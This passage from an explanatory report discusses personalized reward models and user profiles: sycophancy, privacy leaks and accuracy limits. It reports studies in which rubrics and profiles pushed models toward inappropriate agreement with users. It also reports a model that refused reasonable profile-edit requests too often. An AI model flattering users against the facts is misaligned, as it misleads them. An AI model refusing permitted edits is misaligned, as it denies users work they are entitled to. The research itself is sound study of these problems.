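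Written criteria can have the same effect by accident. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge them. After 1,000 steps of training a 3B model, inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with rubrics that emphasized such values and 36.9% with rubrics that emphasized the opposite. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce one, but it grew throughout training. A judge could similarly misread "I like supportive answers" in a user's profile as a request for agreement.

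### What profiles and vectors expose

Anyone who gets access to a written profile can read it, and any language model can use it. An embedding is mostly useful with the model it was trained for, but it may contain the same information. Someone with access to the reward model could infer a user's politics by comparing the scores it gives a liberal and a conservative answer under that user's embedding. The user can't inspect the embedding or challenge what it contains.

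Models can sometimes guess a user's political views from ordinary conversations. Jain and colleagues' participants sent an average of 90 messages, mostly everyday requests, and 71% of them rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate, while 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Zhao and colleagues warn that systems like RLPA could infer political views or health conditions without consent. A readable profile lets the user find and delete such a guess, though the system may infer it again unless it keeps a record of the deletion, as Meta's does.

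Answers can also reveal private details from a user's profile. Wang and colleagues' profiles include physical and mental health and economic status. With a profile, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding needless personal references fell from 100 to 12, while GPT-5.4-mini's stayed at 97. A reward model that favors such references would encourage an assistant to mention a user's depression in an answer that someone else might see. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less data, asking for consent, telling users when an answer relies on their profile, and letting them opt out and delete their data.

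### Limits on what a profile can change

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose leaving out a profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. A developer could also score accuracy separately, without showing the scorer the user's preferences. Adding this score to the preference score wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because a false answer that gains 3 points for agreeing with the user and loses 2 for being wrong still gains a point overall. To keep any profile from overriding accuracy, the developer has to reject false answers before the profile affects the ranking.

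Hiding the whole profile from such a check would cause other mistakes, because a peanut allergy changes which recipe is safe and a user's age may change the right dose of a drug. The check therefore needs facts about the user without their opinions or wish for agreement, but many profiles mix the two in the same paragraph.

Filters can also block reasonable edits. Zhou and colleagues dropped 53 of 128 content warnings from their main test because the language model too often refused or badly misread requests to edit a profile about them. Refusals were most common for requests to see more prejudice or graphic imagery, but someone might want a serious film that includes either.

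The main objection to fixed limits is that someone has to choose them. A ban on confirming false arithmetic is easy to defend, but Jain and colleagues relied on Reddit users to decide who was wrong in personal conflicts, and another community might have disagreed. The opposite results from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggest that people don't share one standard for when an assistant should side with the user. Wang and colleagues add that adapting to a user's emotions may be welcome in a companion app and unwelcome in a factual answer.

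A developer can reduce this problem by applying strict limits only to claims that evidence can settle and to serious risks of harm, while letting profiles influence matters of taste and value. The developer still has to decide which claims are settled. When a limit overrides a profile, the system can notify the user, who can then challenge the decision instead of wondering why an edit had no effect.
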